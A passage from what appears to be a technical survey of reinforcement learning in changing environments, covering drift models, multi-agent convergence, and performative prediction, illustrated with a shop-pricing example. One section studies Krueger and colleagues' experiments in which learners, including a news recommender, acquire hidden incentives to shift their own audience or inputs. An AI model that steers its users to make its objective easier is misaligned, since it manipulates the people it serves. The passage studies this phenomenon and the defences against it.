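|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, average of five data series | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Large maze, average of five data series | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| Large maze, one of the series | 16.2 | 2.4 | 42.9 |

The last row shows that a bad forecast can be worse than none. Without any past offsets, the model of the agent's movements did about as well on its own as the methods that relied on forecasts. But in these tasks only the readings change, while the maze and the rewards stay the same, so the agent can learn how the maze works from old data. An agent in an environment whose rules change cannot fully do this.

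The agents that Run and Ding survey have no separate belief, so if they update beliefs, they do so implicitly inside the network. This avoids having to specify the modes but makes it harder to check what the agent has inferred.

### Drift with a few common causes

A hidden factor often changes many parts of the environment together. In 2025 Dam, in *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to use this. Put the transition probabilities in a table with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. Dam assumes that the table changes at each step by

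ΔP_t = Σ_k u_k(t) v_k w_kᵀ + shock

with a small number K of shared patterns. For pattern k, v_k gives the rows it affects, w_k how it moves probability between next states, and u_k(t) its strength at time t. The shocks are rare and local. Change of this form is called low-rank.

In the shop, K is 1. When taste falls by a point, the chance of a low shelf falls by one percentage point at every price in the full-shelf rows, and the low-shelf rows stay the same. An agent that knew this pattern could use its sales at €5 to update its estimates for €4 and €6, prices it rarely tries.

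Dam's algorithm estimates the patterns, forecasts their strengths and combines the forecast with the observed frequencies. Its regret bound contains a term of order D√(KT), where D is the largest diameter, and a term L × B_r, where L is the longest time between policy updates and B_r is the reward budget. The bound also contains similar terms for transitions. Dam presents this as an improvement from T^(3/4) to √T.

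The bound cannot be correct as stated. A bandit has only one state, so its transitions never change and it automatically meets the low-rank assumption. If the agent updates its policy at least every 100 steps, the bound grows like √T for a fixed budget. But Besbes and colleagues proved that every bandit algorithm loses reward on the order of T^(2/3) in the worst case. The proof seems to fail because it counts only changes since the last policy update. The algorithm averages all past rewards for an action, so older changes bias the average too. The paper has no experiments, so how much an agent can gain from low-rank drift has yet to be shown.

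### When modes leave no trace

In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Amiri and Magnússon argue against inferring the hidden mode. They prove that for any method of guessing which of m modes is active, there is an environment where the guess is right with probability 1/m, no better than chance.

In the environment they construct, all modes have the same transition probabilities, and each step draws a new mode at random, independently of the last. The guess may use past states and actions, but not rewards. Since the mode affects neither the states nor the actions, they contain no information about it.

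We can conclude very little from this about modes that do affect what the agent observes. In the earlier example, where a lamp's colour depends on which action was rewarded one step ago, an agent can use the colour to guess the current mode correctly 89% of the time. Inference would also have little value in Amiri and Magnússon's construction, because yesterday's mode would not help to predict today's even if rewards revealed it, and the averaged environment already describes the agent's situation exactly.

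They also argue, correctly, that different hidden processes can produce the same observations, but this need not matter for decisions. If two models give the same probabilities for all observations and rewards under every policy, then every policy earns the same expected reward in both. The difference matters only if the models agree for the policies the agent has used so far but not for others, in which case the agent needs to explore.

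### The cost of a larger state

Counting the hidden factor as part of the state makes the environment stationary, but it can greatly lengthen the mixing time. With taste fixed, the shelf's starting level has less than one percentage point of influence after a week. Now let taste switch between 80 and 120 with probability 0.01 per day. If it is 120 today, the chance that it is 120 after t days is

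0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^t

The excess over 0.5 takes 194 days to fall below one percentage point. If each level of taste lasts 1,000 days on average instead of 100, this takes more than five years.

Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, study this problem for agents that move between tasks, where the current task is part of the state. They state that the mixing time is at least half the diameter. This is true if the diameter is the smallest number of steps that can connect the two most distant states, but not if it is the expected number of steps, as in their formal definition. For example, an environment that draws one of 100 tasks at random at every step mixes in one step, but takes 100 steps on average to reach a particular task.

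Their main argument does not need this bound. If the best policy stays in one region of the state space for a long time on each visit, the process must mix slowly. They prove that when environments grow while keeping such regions, the mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states. When they measured mixing times for good policies on sequences of Atari games, the mixing times increased with the number of tasks and the time spent on each.

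Guarantees that depend on mixing require a run much longer than the mixing time. If each level of taste lasts 1,000 days, a ten-year run contains only about four periods, far too few to be representative. An agent that updates its policy more often than the process mixes tends to favour whatever works in the current task. Riemer and colleagues call this myopic bias.

*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that fits its policy to past data eventually reaches the best possible policy, even in a changing environment that never resets. This result describes the limit of infinite data, so it does not establish how good the policy will be after ten years.

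Slow mixing makes it hard to learn a model, though an agent that already has one can still use it. In the worked example, the shop recognised a switch within two days even though each level of taste lasted 100 days on average, but it already knew the two levels and how often they switched. Estimating the switching rate to within about 30% takes around ten switches, or 1,000 days. An agent that can learn the modes in advance, from a simulator or other shops' records, can avoid much of this delay.

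### When is a model better than forgetting?

The benefit of recognising a mode depends on how long the mode lasts. When taste is 80 half the time and 120 the other half, always charging the right price earns €10 more per full-shelf day than charging a constant €5. Each day at the old price after a switch costs €40, so inferring the mode is worthwhile only if detecting a switch takes less than a quarter of the mode's average length, or 25 days for modes that average 100 days. A shop that observes its sales needs a day or two, but one that observes only the shelf needs about 20 days, because many days start with a low shelf and provide no evidence. That delay reduces its advantage over a constant €5 from €10 a day to about €2.

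The modes also have to recur. If taste settles at a new level of 100, the shop's model has no mode for it. Expected sales are halfway between the two modes' predictions at every price, and a typical fluctuation of ten items multiplies or divides the odds between the two modes by 55. The belief swings from near-certainty in one mode to near-certainty in the other, so the shop keeps switching between €4 and €6, although €5 would earn €10 a day more. A learner that forgot old data could settle on €5.

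An agent can limit such swings by giving each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does. *BAPR* (2026), a method for controlling robots whose dynamics switch between modes, does this, and the paper does not treat the resulting belief as a calibrated probability. At a tenth of the usual weight, the same fluctuation would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, but the agent would need about ten times as much evidence to recognise a real switch.

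## What goes wrong when the policy and the environment change at the same pace?

Windows, restarts, beliefs and forecasts all need data that represent the environment fairly. But the agent's policy determines which actions it tries and when. If the policy and the environment change at the same pace, the agent may try one action mostly under good conditions and another mostly under bad ones. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct the comparison between the two actions.

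### Confusing actions with times

Suppose taste alternates between ten weeks at 110 and ten weeks at 90. Average full-shelf takings are then:

| Price | Taste 110 | Taste 90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | €280 | €200 | €240 |
| €6 | €300 | €180 | €240 |

Suppose the shop also changes its price every ten weeks, and happens to charge €6 while taste is high and €4 while it is low. It records €300 a day at €6 and €200 at €4, so €6 seems better by €100 a day. If it charged €6 while taste was low and €4 while it was high, €4 would seem better by €100 a day.

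If takings vary by about €50 from day to day, the standard error of this difference is €10 after 50 full-shelf days at each price, and €1 after 5,000. More data therefore makes the shop more certain of a difference that doesn't exist on average.

The bias disappears when one pace is much faster than the other. A shop that changed its price every day, or one that kept each price for many years, would try both prices about equally often at each level of taste. It would then find averages close to €240 for both prices.

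Price and taste can also move together because the shop reacts to past sales. A shop that raises its price after good sales and lowers it after bad ones will charge high prices mostly when taste is high. Some random exploration protects against this if the shop compares prices using only the days when it set the price at random.

### An agent that almost never sees itself move

In an MDP, the same confusion can distort the agent's estimate of where its actions lead. Cheung and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in each, which we can picture as two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. In environment X, red keeps the agent in its room and blue moves it to the other room. Environment Y swaps the buttons' effects. In either environment, the agent can change rooms with one press, so both have a diameter of 1.

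The agent estimates transition probabilities from its last W steps. With W = 1,000, the example has four phases:

| Steps | Environment | Policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | X | Red in room 1, blue in room 2 | Red keeps the agent in room 1 250 times |
| 251–500 | Y | Red in room 1, blue in room 2 | Red moves it to room 2 once, then blue keeps it there 249 times |
| 501–750 | X | Blue in room 1, red in room 2 | Red keeps it in room 2 250 times |
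| 751–1,000 | Y | Blue in room 1, red in room 2 | Red moves it to room 1 once, then blue keeps it there 249 times |

In each room, pressing red has moved the agent once in 251 presses, and pressing blue has never moved it in 249, so the estimated probabilities of leaving are 1/251 and 0. An agent that trusted these estimates would expect to need 251 steps to change rooms. In general, the estimated diameter is W/4 + 1, although the true diameter is 1 throughout.

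The data are so lopsided because a successful press takes the agent to a room where its policy picks the button that keeps it there, so it observes one success and then repeated failures. If the agent had picked buttons at random, it would have found that each one moves it about half the time, and it would have estimated the diameter to be about 2.

Optimistic algorithms, such as the sliding-window method described earlier, plan for the most favourable transition probabilities within a margin of error of their estimates. The margin shrinks as observations accumulate because random error does too. But here the estimates are wrong because the environment changed, so a longer window narrows the margin without correcting the error, leaving the true probabilities further outside it. The table gives the expected number of steps to change rooms, using Cheung and colleagues' formula for the margin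 with 95% confidence and a million-step run.

| Window W | Estimates alone | With the margin of error | With an extra margin η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 251 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2,501 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 25,001 | 19 | 6.5 |

Cheung and colleagues prove that every environment within the usual margin has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W). This loosens their bound on lost reward, which multiplies estimation errors by the diameter of an environment within the margin.

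### What a wider margin repairs, and what it costs

Their remedy, confidence widening, adds a constant η to the margin for transitions. This lets the planner shift a further η/2 of probability towards the other room, so the expected trip in the example takes at most 2/η steps, or ten steps when η = 0.2.

The proof has two cases each time the agent computes a new policy. If the current transition probabilities lie within the widened margin, the margin contains a real environment with a small diameter, and the usual argument based on optimism works. Otherwise, the current probabilities differ from the window's average by more than η, so the environment must have used at least about η of its total variation budget, V, during the window. This can happen in only about V/η windows.

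In the first case the extra optimism reduces reward, and in the second the window's data are misleading. The resulting losses, Tη and VW/η, lead to the slower T^(3/4) rate given earlier. In the earlier example, with a budget of 10 over a million steps, the best η is about 0.056, so the second case can arise in at most about 180 windows.

Researchers usually expect a tighter margin to give a better guarantee, but the example shows that this can fail under drift. It does not show that an algorithm without widening would lose more reward, because Cheung and colleagues chose the agent's policies by hand to fit the changes in the environment rather than deriving them from a learning rule. A limited budget also prevents the environment from changing this much in every window. Cheung and colleagues mention that widening is unnecessary in some problems, such as stock control for a single item with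 a fixed ordering cost, where the known structure of the transitions avoids the difficulty.

### When the changing factor is another learner

When two agents learn in the same environment, each one's policy is a hidden factor for the other. Matching pennies is the standard example. Players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the choices match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. Let u be A's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let v be the same difference for B. A's average reward is uv and B's is −uv. At u = v = 0, each player chooses heads half the time and neither can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is the game's Nash equilibrium.

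Suppose each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward:

u ← u + αv

v ← v − αu

If A leans towards heads, B gains by leaning towards tails. Then A gains by leaning towards tails, B by leaning towards heads, and so on. Each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², by 1 + α², so the players' strategies circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. With α = 0.01, one circle takes about 630 steps, and the distance from equilibrium doubles every 13,900 steps until the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

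At almost every moment, each player's frozen environment has a clear best action, but that action changes about as fast as the player can learn it. Over a full cycle, the average policies are close to the equilibrium. In games without states, averaging past policies can therefore find the equilibrium, even though the players never settle there. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks.

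### Slowing one player down

Now let A take steps of size α and B much larger steps of size β. B then spends most of its time playing nearly the best response to A's current policy. Whenever A leans towards heads, B plays tails almost every time, which pushes A back towards the middle. A overshoots slightly while B is changing sides. For small steps, the equations give

|u| ≤ √(α/β)

once the initial transient is over. If B is 100 times faster, A's probability of heads stays between 0.45 and 0.55. B's probability still swings all the way from 0 to 1, so only the slow player ends up near the equilibrium.

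*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind for zero-sum games with states, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players see the state, their own actions and the rewards, but not each other's actions. Each player uses a policy gradient method, which estimates from that player's own experience how to change their policy to raise their reward. The guarantee requires that the game have some chance of ending at every step and that the distribution of starting states give adequate access to the states that matter.

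For a target error ε, the slow player's step size is of order ε^10.5 and the fast player's is of order ε^6. The number of episodes required grows polynomially in 1/ε and the size of the game. Over those episodes, the slow player's policies achieve an average value within ε of the equilibrium value, even if each faces its worst-case opponent. The proof shows that the fast player stays close to a best response. It also uses the fact that, against a fixed opponent, a policy that no small change can improve is close to the best one overall.

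At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the guarantee requires the fast player's steps to be about 30,000 times larger than the slow player's. In matching pennies, a ratio of 100 was enough for the same error. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these powers of ε and expect they can be improved. The guarantee covers only the slow player, so finding good policies for both requires a second run with the roles swapped. The players must also agree in advance who will be slow, which is a limitation for agents that are supposed to learn independently.

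### Smoother choices, and games with more players

Players can also stop the cycle by responding less sharply. In *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002), each player estimates the value Q(a) of every action a from its own rewards and moves its policy towards a "smooth best response". A common choice gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where a small τ means that the player nearly always picks the best action. Each player's value estimates adapt faster than its policy, as in actor-critic methods, so the estimates are nearly correct for the other players' current policies.

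In matching pennies, the policies near equilibrium then approximately follow

du/dt = v/τ − u

dv/dt = −u/τ − v

The terms with τ make the players circle, and the terms −u and −v pull them inwards, so they spiral into the equilibrium even though both policies change equally fast. Leslie and Collins prove convergence with probability one for all two-player zero-sum games without states, and for games with any number of players who share the same rewards. The limit is a Nash distribution, in which every player's policy is a smooth best response to the others. It approaches a Nash equilibrium as τ shrinks. Their paper *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* shows that agents that choose by value alone cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium. At a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same value, so the values do not determine how often the player should use each one.

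With three players, smoothing may not be enough to stabilize learning. Suppose player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If all three policies change at the same speed, the equilibrium is unstable when the softmax temperature τ is below 0.25, and small deviations grow into a lasting cycle. At τ = 0.25, a player is about 55 times as likely to choose an action that always wins as one that always loses.

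Leslie and Collins prove that the players converge if their policies change at different speeds. If player 1 is the slowest and leans towards heads, player 3 has time to respond with tails, and player 2 follows player 3. Player 1 then does better by moving towards tails, so its lean towards heads shrinks. Different speeds also produce convergence in Shapley's game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win gives a reward of 1 and a draw or loss gives 0. But Leslie and Collins have no proof that different speeds produce convergence in games with shared rewards and more than two players, because the fast players may have several equilibria to choose from.

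The players do not need to agree on their speeds. Each can draw an exponent ρ at random between 0.5 and 1 and use a policy step of size n^−ρ at update n. With probability one, no two players draw the same exponent, but their speeds may remain similar for a long time. With exponents of 0.70 and 0.72, the slower player's steps are still 76% as large as the faster player's after a million updates.

### Holding policies fixed in phases

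Agents can also learn and change their policies at different times. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for a long phase while it learns the values of its actions, and revises the policy only at the end. If all agents use the same schedule, each faces an ordinary MDP during a phase, and the standard results for Q-learning apply.

Holding policies fixed during each phase makes the learned values accurate but does not always stop the players from cycling. In matching pennies, A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Suppose both play heads during one phase. B learns that tails is better and switches for the next phase. A then switches to tails, B to heads, and A back to heads. The players return to their starting policies after four phases, however long the phases last. No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium in this game, so players restricted to such policies cannot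 settle on a stable pair.

Phases are more useful in weakly acyclic games, such as games with shared rewards. In these games, players can reach an equilibrium from any set of deterministic policies by switching to best responses one at a time. Switching simultaneously can still cause problems. If two players are rewarded for choosing the same action but start with different ones, each learns to switch, and they swap actions forever. Random inertia solves this problem. If each player keeps its old policy with probability 0.2, exactly one of them switches with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so they match after about three phases on average.

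*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes the need for players to change their policies on a common schedule. One player may then change its policy during another's phase, making some of the other player's data out of date. The main change from an earlier method by Arslan and Yüksel is a constant step size, which quickly reduces the weight of old data. Inertia also creates quiet periods in which the players can correct their estimates.

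In a weakly acyclic game, the players' policies provably form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. The proof requires small enough step sizes, phases long enough for those step sizes, and a longest phase at most a fixed multiple of the shortest. Exploration must also be rare, and every state must be reachable from every other. Once at an equilibrium, players with accurate values have no reason to leave. Away from equilibrium, inertia gives them some chance of making the right changes one at a time. Over a long run, they spend most of their time at equilibrium if mistaken departures are much rarer than successful arrivals.

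In their simulation, two players moved between a cheap and an expensive state. They did best by matching actions in the cheap state and choosing different ones in the expensive state, which helped them leave it. Phases lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 steps, with a step size of 0.08, inertia of 0.2 and random actions 5% of the time. The share of 500 trials in which the policies formed an equilibrium rose as follows:

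| Step | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At equilibrium | 26.4% | 62.0% | 72.8% | 97.4% | 98.4% |

The players needed only about four phases each, but the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching equilibrium in this game over two rounds of policy changes is about 0.2^16, or one in 150 billion. The theorem applies only if estimation errors are even rarer than that, which would require much smaller steps and longer phases. The simulation was not run with shrinking steps or without inertia, so it does not show how much the step sizes and inertia each contribute.

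### Can equally fast players converge?

Several newer methods converge without making one player slower than the other. One approach is to anticipate the other player's change, as in the extragradient method. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and apply those gradients from their original positions. In matching pennies, each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + v², by 1 − α² + α⁴. With a step size of α = 0.01, the distance halves every 13,900 steps, whereas plain gradient steps double it in the same time. Daskalakis and colleagues found that the method also converged in experiments on small games with states, but they left a proof as an open problem.

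Optimistic gradient methods achieve a similar effect by using the previous gradient to predict the next. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) contrasts them with standard methods, whose latest policies commonly diverge or cycle. The same idea works for regret matching, which favours actions that would have earned more than the player's actual choices. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) proves that a predictive version with no step size to tune converges in zero-sum games without states. The distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, whether the players update simultaneously or in turn. In 240 randomly generated games, the measured rates agreed with the theory.

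Learning is harder when players see only their own rewards and not each other's actions. Fiegel and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee that the current policies' error shrinks faster than T^(−1/4) after T rounds, although averages of past policies can achieve T^(−1/2). Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds with the current policies and 100 with the averages.

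Players learn from each other's mistakes, so learning slows as they approach equilibrium. In Fiegel and colleagues' example, one player does not know a small feature of the payoffs, of size ε, that determines its equilibrium policy. If the other player is a distance δ from its own equilibrium, this feature changes the first player's rewards by only about δε. As δ shrinks, the first player's actions all earn nearly the same reward, and the feature becomes harder to detect. To detect it, the sum of (δε)² over all T rounds must reach about 1. If both players are to have errors of about f, then δ and ε are both about f, so Tf⁴ ≈ 1 and f ≈ T^(−1/4).

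Fiegel and colleagues also give methods that achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. One of them uses regularisation, a penalty that pulls policies away from the extremes. In matching pennies, a pull towards equal probabilities can be added to the updates:

u ← u + α(v − τu)

v ← v − α(u + τv)

With α = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium halves about every 730 steps. In other games, a fixed penalty shifts the equilibrium, so the players must reduce the penalty over time.

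In zero-sum games with states, researchers have often had each learner update some of its estimates faster than others, rather than having one player learn faster than the other. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) proves that two players using the same kind of algorithm converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one. Each player keeps a value for every state and a separate value for every action, and *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) describes the method as updating these at different speeds. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) give each agent a fast critic that follows recent rewards and a slow one that estimates long-run values. Their method converges to approximate equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and among any number of agents with identical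 interests.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a much faster rate. Each player keeps a fast-moving average of its reward estimates, changes its policy more slowly, and changes the state values it plans with more slowly still. It updates those values only after the game has visited every state, so that a rarely visited state's target does not change several times between visits. After t rounds, the error of the current policies shrinks like t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate that held throughout the run was slightly slower than t^(−1/9). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds at the new rate, compared with about a billion at the earlier one.

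The constants again make the bound less useful than its rate suggests. Zhang's formula contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−9/4), which is about 178 at γ = 0.9. With two actions per player and one step on average to reach any state, the bound becomes informative only after about 50 million rounds, even if we set the hidden constant to 1 and ignore the logarithms. The theorem also assumes that the players keep reaching every state under any policies.

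If the players know the rules of the game, they can avoid the noise. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) treats both players identically. Each iteration evaluates their current policies, then solves a regularised game in every state. The policies converge to equilibrium if the regularisation penalty shrinks steadily, but can cycle without regularisation. The method can compute an equilibrium, but independent agents can't use it to learn one from experience.

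Most of these guarantees require the agents' interests to be opposed or identical. The interests of two rival shops are neither, because each gains by taking customers from the other but both gain if prices are high. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that in general games, agents may keep cycling within a set of policies even when they all learn accurate values.

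## What if the agent's own actions move the hidden factor?

An agent's actions can change a hidden factor that is not a learner, as when motors wear out or customers get used to low prices. Action-dependent drift is change that the agent's own past actions help cause. An agent that mistakes this drift for outside change can keep making its situation worse.

### Mistaking wear for weather

Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that does one task a day. It earns a return of 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out the motors, which lowers later returns for both walking and running. Suppose each day of running lowers all later returns by 1%. Running still earns 25% more than walking on any day, so an agent that tracks the best policy for the present always runs. Over 100 days it earns about 634, while a robot that always walked would earn 800. The walking robot's total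 is higher from day 48 onward.

The same mistake distorts forecasts. If the robot runs for ten days, the return it could get from walking falls from 8 to about 7.2. Prognosticator, the forecasting method described earlier, would extend this decline and predict about 6.5 after another ten days. But if the robot switched to walking, the wear would stop and the return would stay at 7.2. Data from a robot that mostly walks would instead make running look harmless.

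Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, estimates how a policy's performance would change if the robot followed that policy. Like Prognosticator, it reweights past data, but it does so twice, once to estimate what the policy would have earned on a given day and once to estimate how the policy's actions the day before would have changed the motors. Suppose the robot chose at random each day, running on 80% of past days and walking on the rest, and we want to evaluate constant walking. Each walking day then has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so a pair of consecutive walking days has a weight of 5 × 5 = 25, and all other pairs have a weight of zero.

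OPEN then predicts each day's performance from the previous day's. The reweighted estimates are very noisy, and noise in a regression's input pulls the estimated slope towards zero. If the noise and the performance have the same mean square, the estimated slope is half its true value, however much data there is. OPEN avoids this by first predicting each day's performance from the estimate for the day before, whose noise is uncorrelated with the current day's, and then using that prediction as the input.

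OPEN generally predicted future performance with less bias than Prognosticator or methods that ignored the change in simulations of the toy robot, a car whose engine weakens with use, and air ambulances that wear out while demand also changes. It also did better in a diabetes simulation where all change came from outside, which Chandak and colleagues attribute to Prognosticator's sensitivity to its settings. When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its total error was higher.

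The method assumes that a policy's current performance is enough to predict how that performance will change. This holds for the toy robot but can fail for a shop, which could take €250 a day whether taste is rising or falling. Using several past days helps in such cases. OPEN only evaluates policies, and Chandak and colleagues leave the search for a good one to future work.

### A test for short-sighted learners

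If the robot planned far enough ahead and could observe the wear, it would learn to walk. Sometimes, though, a designer doesn't want an agent to use its influence on the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

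One apparent safeguard is to set the discount factor γ to 0, so that the learner values only the immediate reward. To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past. The hidden state is the agent's last action, which it does not observe. Its rewards are:

| Last action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
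| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, and it passes the test if it does. An agent that maximizes long-term reward should cooperate, since constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5.

Q-learning with γ = 0 simply averages the rewards for each action. If the agent picks a random action 10% of the time, it takes its preferred action on 95% of steps, because half of the random picks match it. Under a fixed preference, the averages are:

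| Preferred action | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.05 |
| Defect | 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.45 | 0.05 × 0 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.95 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in both rows. Now suppose the agent alternates between long phases of preferring each action, with equal time in both. Then 95% of its defections come from defecting phases, so defecting averages 0.05 × 0.45 − 0.95 × 0.45 = −0.405. Cooperation comes mostly from cooperating phases and averages −0.095. Cooperation therefore looks better by 0.31, although defecting would have earned more at every moment. This is the same confusion of actions with times as in the previous section, except that here the agent creates the good and bad times.

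The reversal can also occur when the phases are unequal. The reward table implies that cooperating looks better whenever the agent switches actions less than half as often as it would if it drew each action independently at the same overall rates.

In Krueger and colleagues' first five runs, three agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, ten did, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. In these runs the two estimates stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. They can stay there because of the rewards shown in the table. While the agent cooperates, its rare defections earn 0.5 and raise the estimate for defecting until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. Then the agent defects repeatedly, earns −0.5 each time after the first, and the estimate for defecting falls back. If the estimates are equal and the agent cooperates on a share c of all steps,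 both must equal −(1 − c)/2. At −0.07 this gives c = 86%, consistent with the observed 80 to 90%.

The result depends on how the runs began. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one artificial memory of a bad defection and set the starting state to "cooperate". Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment proves that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives no reason to think this failure is common. The agents that failed the test by cooperating received much higher rewards, about −0.07 per step compared with about −0.48 for those that defected. Cooperation counts as failure here only because the designer wanted the agents to ignore their influence on the future.

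### A slower loop that rewards influence

The failure was much easier to produce when a second learning process ran on top of the first. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. After every T steps, an outer loop replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the step size. Krueger and colleagues combined this with a simple policy-gradient learner that had γ = 0 and passed the test on its own.

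The outer loop ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. At that step, a learner that had always cooperated earned 0 and one that had always defected earned −0.5. The inner learner's updates ignored the effect of an action on the next reward, but the outer loop favored learners whose actions had raised it. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Short intervals helped because they gave the outer loop more chances to select, and large populations helped because some learner was more likely to happen to cooperate.

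Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, where the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating learners, one of which starts to defect. It earns 0.5 once, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. The copy also earns 0.5 once, because its environment still has "cooperate" as the last action, but by then the original is earning −0.5. One step later both defectors earn −0.5 and the cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, and selection favours cooperation because of this correlation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with a policy-gradient method that maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for T above 1.

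The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction was zero for both if it ignored its effect on later data. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the first number, the second had no variance on the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number but removes the variance σ² from the second, so it lowers the total error if σ² is above 0.25. Ordinary training almost never produced this strategy, but population-based training with large populations often did.

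Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner arrives after it, so it gains no advantage in the ranking. Context swapping reduced cooperation and the prediction trick to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also kept every Q-learning agent from cooperating most of the time.

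### The recommender simulation

To see whether the same thing could happen in a less artificial task, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. When a user arrives at each step, a small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click and puts one at the top. Users become more loyal to the service in proportion to their interest in the top article, and loyal types visit more often. Showing an article also raises the user's interest in that type, at a tenth of the rate used for loyalty.

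In this simulation, the audience changed under any recommender, and a single user type usually dominated after a few hundred steps. The experiment tested whether selection by an outer loop would increase the change. The outer loop was population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps in 20 trials with 20 learners each. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

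Greater accuracy might itself cause a recommender to change its audience more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners of equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, learners trained with population-based training still changed their audience more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they changed it less. This supports the idea that the outer loop selected for influence, though only in learners accurate enough to benefit from it. The pattern also appeared only when the service started with a roughly even mix of users and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

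Context swapping did not work here. It had no clear effect on how users changed when population-based training was used, and it slowed learning when population-based training was not used. As the copies of the environment drifted apart, their best recommendations diverged, so a learner that kept moving between them faced a harder task. The method depends on near-identical copies, but real audiences differ, and the agent's influence makes them differ more.

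### Retraining until nothing changes

Designers often respond to change by retraining on recent data. If the model itself causes the change, the retrained model changes the data again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this loop for predictive models. In one example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

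A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would on the data that other model would produce. A stable model might not be optimal, because a different model might change the data in a way that lets it do better.

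The shop can illustrate the difference. Suppose high prices gradually put customers off, so that at a constant price taste settles at

taste = 130 − 6 × price

With a full shelf and any price allowed, the best price for a fixed taste is taste/20. A shop that waits for taste to settle and then picks the best price for it follows the rule

next price = 6.5 − 0.3 × current price

Starting at €6, it charges €4.70, €5.09, €4.97 and so on, approaching €5. At that price taste is 100, and €5 is the best price for a taste of 100, so €5 is stable. But it isn't optimal:

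| Constant price | Taste | Takings on a full-shelf day |
|---|---|---|
| €4 | 106 | €264 |
| €5 | 100 | €250 |
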